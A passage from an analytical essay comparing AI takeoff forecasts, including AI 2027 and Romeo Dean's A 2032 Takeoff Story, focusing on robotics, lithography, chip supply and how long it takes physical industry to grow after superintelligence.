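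The SpaceX example is weaker than it looks, because a company can choose to stay private and SpaceX was flying cargo to the International Space Station by 2012, ten years after its founding. Ten years is still a long time in a takeoff forecast. More importantly, a factory depends on many other things working, and a team can't postpone the difficult ones as it might postpone a software feature.

Another reader asked how much the forecasts depended on robots that could reliably build power plants, mines and fabs. The project replied that robotics and AI research advance together, so companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to having robots that can do this work. It agreed that chips, power and equipment are bottlenecks but did not think they were severe enough to prevent the growth it describes.

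That reply is reasonable for robot control, which better AI research should improve. But it hardly addresses gear suppliers, permits or durable hands, which Tesla still lacked in October 2026.

### A slower path

Romeo Dean, who worked on *AI 2027*, wrote his own scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, in late 2025. In it, AI does not fully automate coding until January 2033, so industry has seven years to change first. Dean wrote it over three Sundays and says it is not well researched, but it describes the physical side of takeoff in more detail than most formal models do.

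Much of Dean's scenario concerns lithography. China starts about 15 years behind ASML and then advances twice as fast as ASML did, by taking apart its machines, hiring its former staff and spending heavily. It mass-produces machines good enough for 7 nanometre chips by late 2027 and EUV machines by early 2031. Dean later talked to experts and came to think there was only about a 30% chance of this happening so soon. The chip supply in his scenario therefore depends on a skill that takes years to acquire, which GATE's adjustment costs and METR's growth rates cannot represent.

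Robots also spread gradually. By 2032 China has 200 million, at about $2,000 each, and makes another 100 million a year. The United States has 40 million, at five times the price per robot. Most do simple handling, construction and installation. China installed around 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, so its output has to double roughly every year for eight years, which would be remarkable but would not require a sudden jump. If world humanoid shipments kept doubling every eight months from their late-2026 rate, they would reach about 33 million a year by late 2032. The price is harder to believe. On Todd's cost assumptions, a humanoid would still cost about $5,000 at 100 million a year, though simpler robots could be cheaper.

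The scenario has two branches after 2033. In one, researchers find algorithms that learn from far less data, and superintelligence arrives within months. In the other, AI has to learn from experience on the job, which takes longer. China's chip production doubles every year as robots help build and run its fabs, while Western production grows 1.6-fold a year. China reaches superintelligence in mid-2035, takes charge of nearly a billion robots and achieves a doubling time of a month.

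A month is far shorter than Binder's four to eight months for an economy with improved methods, and Dean relies on unspecified advances in mining, materials and physics. But his story shows how a delay in software gives robot makers, fabs and power companies more time to expand, so the physical economy could change much sooner after superintelligence arrived. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, superintelligence arrives before most of the machines it needs have been built.

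One reader doubted that China's lead in electricity would matter much for AI. The reader calculated that solar panels and batteries to run a $20,000 chip almost continuously in Texas would cost about $4,100. If that is right, chips would limit data centres before electricity did, as long as developers could get permission to build. The calculation does not apply to steel mills and chemical plants, which use far more energy per dollar of equipment.

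### The assumption that matters most

People often cite these forecasts together. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, for example, compares its most extreme case, in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, with Davidson's model, GATE and *AI 2027*. But these forecasts are answers to different questions, and only some include physical industry.

| Forecast | Chip supply | Delays in building | Physical work | Main output |
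|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Grows with spending and better designs | About a year for new chip designs | Outside its milestones | Date when AI can do all mental tasks |
| *GATE* | A planner chooses how much to invest | Extra cost for rapid expansion | Same as mental work | GDP, investment and automation |
| AI Futures Model | Extrapolated, with slowing growth | None for factories | Left out | Dates for AI abilities |
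| METR | Extrapolated, with slowing growth | None for factories | Left out | Share of AI research automated |
| *AI 2027* | Projected from the supply chain | Months to build or convert factories | Robots follow superintelligence within a year | A story with dates and robot numbers |
| *AI 2040* | Two governments control it | Governments cap growth | Nearly all jobs gone by 2036–37 | A recommended course of events |
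| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | Separate paths for China and the West | Years to master lithography | Robots spread before AI automates research | A story with dates and robot numbers |

The next table uses the simple transition model to show how much each assumption matters, starting from the dates in *AI 2027* and changing one at a time. Physical transformation here means that total output has doubled.

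| Assumption changed | Year output doubles |
|---|---|
| None: automated industry starts in mid-2028 and doubles yearly by itself | 2031 |
| Going from superhuman coding to superintelligence takes three years, not nine months | 2033 |
| Automated industry takes two years to double by itself | 2034 |
| Investors put in 1% of ordinary output, not 13% | 2035 |
| AI automates research in 2032, as in METR's median | 2036 |
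| Robots cannot do most physical work until 2040 | 2043 |

The date depends most on when machines can do physical work and least on the speed of the software explosion, which dominates the debate about takeoff. The industrial reader's guess for a mature robotics company is 2040, which is also Erdil's median for full automation. Even half the delay implied by 2040 would move the date to 2037, later than any of the other changes would move it.

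The assumptions are not independent, because superintelligence might solve in months the problems that have held robotics back for decades. It could design better hands and train robots in simulation, but somebody would still have to build the hands, test them until they wear out and rebuild them. In *AI 2027*, about a year passes between superintelligence and mass production of capable robots. None of the four formal models estimates this interval. Davidson's milestones cover only mental work, GATE does not separate mental from physical work, and the other two models end before the industrial stage begins.
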